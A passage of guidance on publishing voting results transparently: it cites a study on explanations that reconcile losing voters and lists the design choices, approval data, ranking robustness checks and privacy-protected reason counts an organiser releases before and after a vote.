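In experiments with more than 600 participants, Sharadha Alape Suryanarayana and co-authors found in 2022 that explanations of a voting result made people more satisfied when the result was the one they had liked least. Explanations that a computer built from the properties of the voting rule worked about as well as ones written by people. An organiser could use them to help losing voters accept a fair result, or an unfair one. A town that prints a proof should label it as a justification of the count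 and keep residents' own reasons under a separate heading.

### What to publish

Before the vote, the organiser should publish:

- the question, the rule, the principles behind it and the definition of a tie
- the names of those who made these choices (the OECD includes a question about who had the final say over the design in its evaluation of deliberative processes)
- how it will verify accounts and choose what each participant reads.

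After the vote, it should add:

- the approval matrix, with codes in place of names, and a record of which proposals and arguments each person saw
- the final labels for each message, with the number that authors corrected
- the ranking with and without unconfirmed accounts
- how often resampling reverses each pair of neighbours in the ranking
- how many people approve nothing on the final list, and the largest group among them that shares a proposal
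- for each reason, some quotations, the number of people who gave it, the number who confirmed it, and the proposal's support without them.

If a reason has only a few supporters, the organiser may have to give their number as a range, such as "fewer than five", to protect their privacy.
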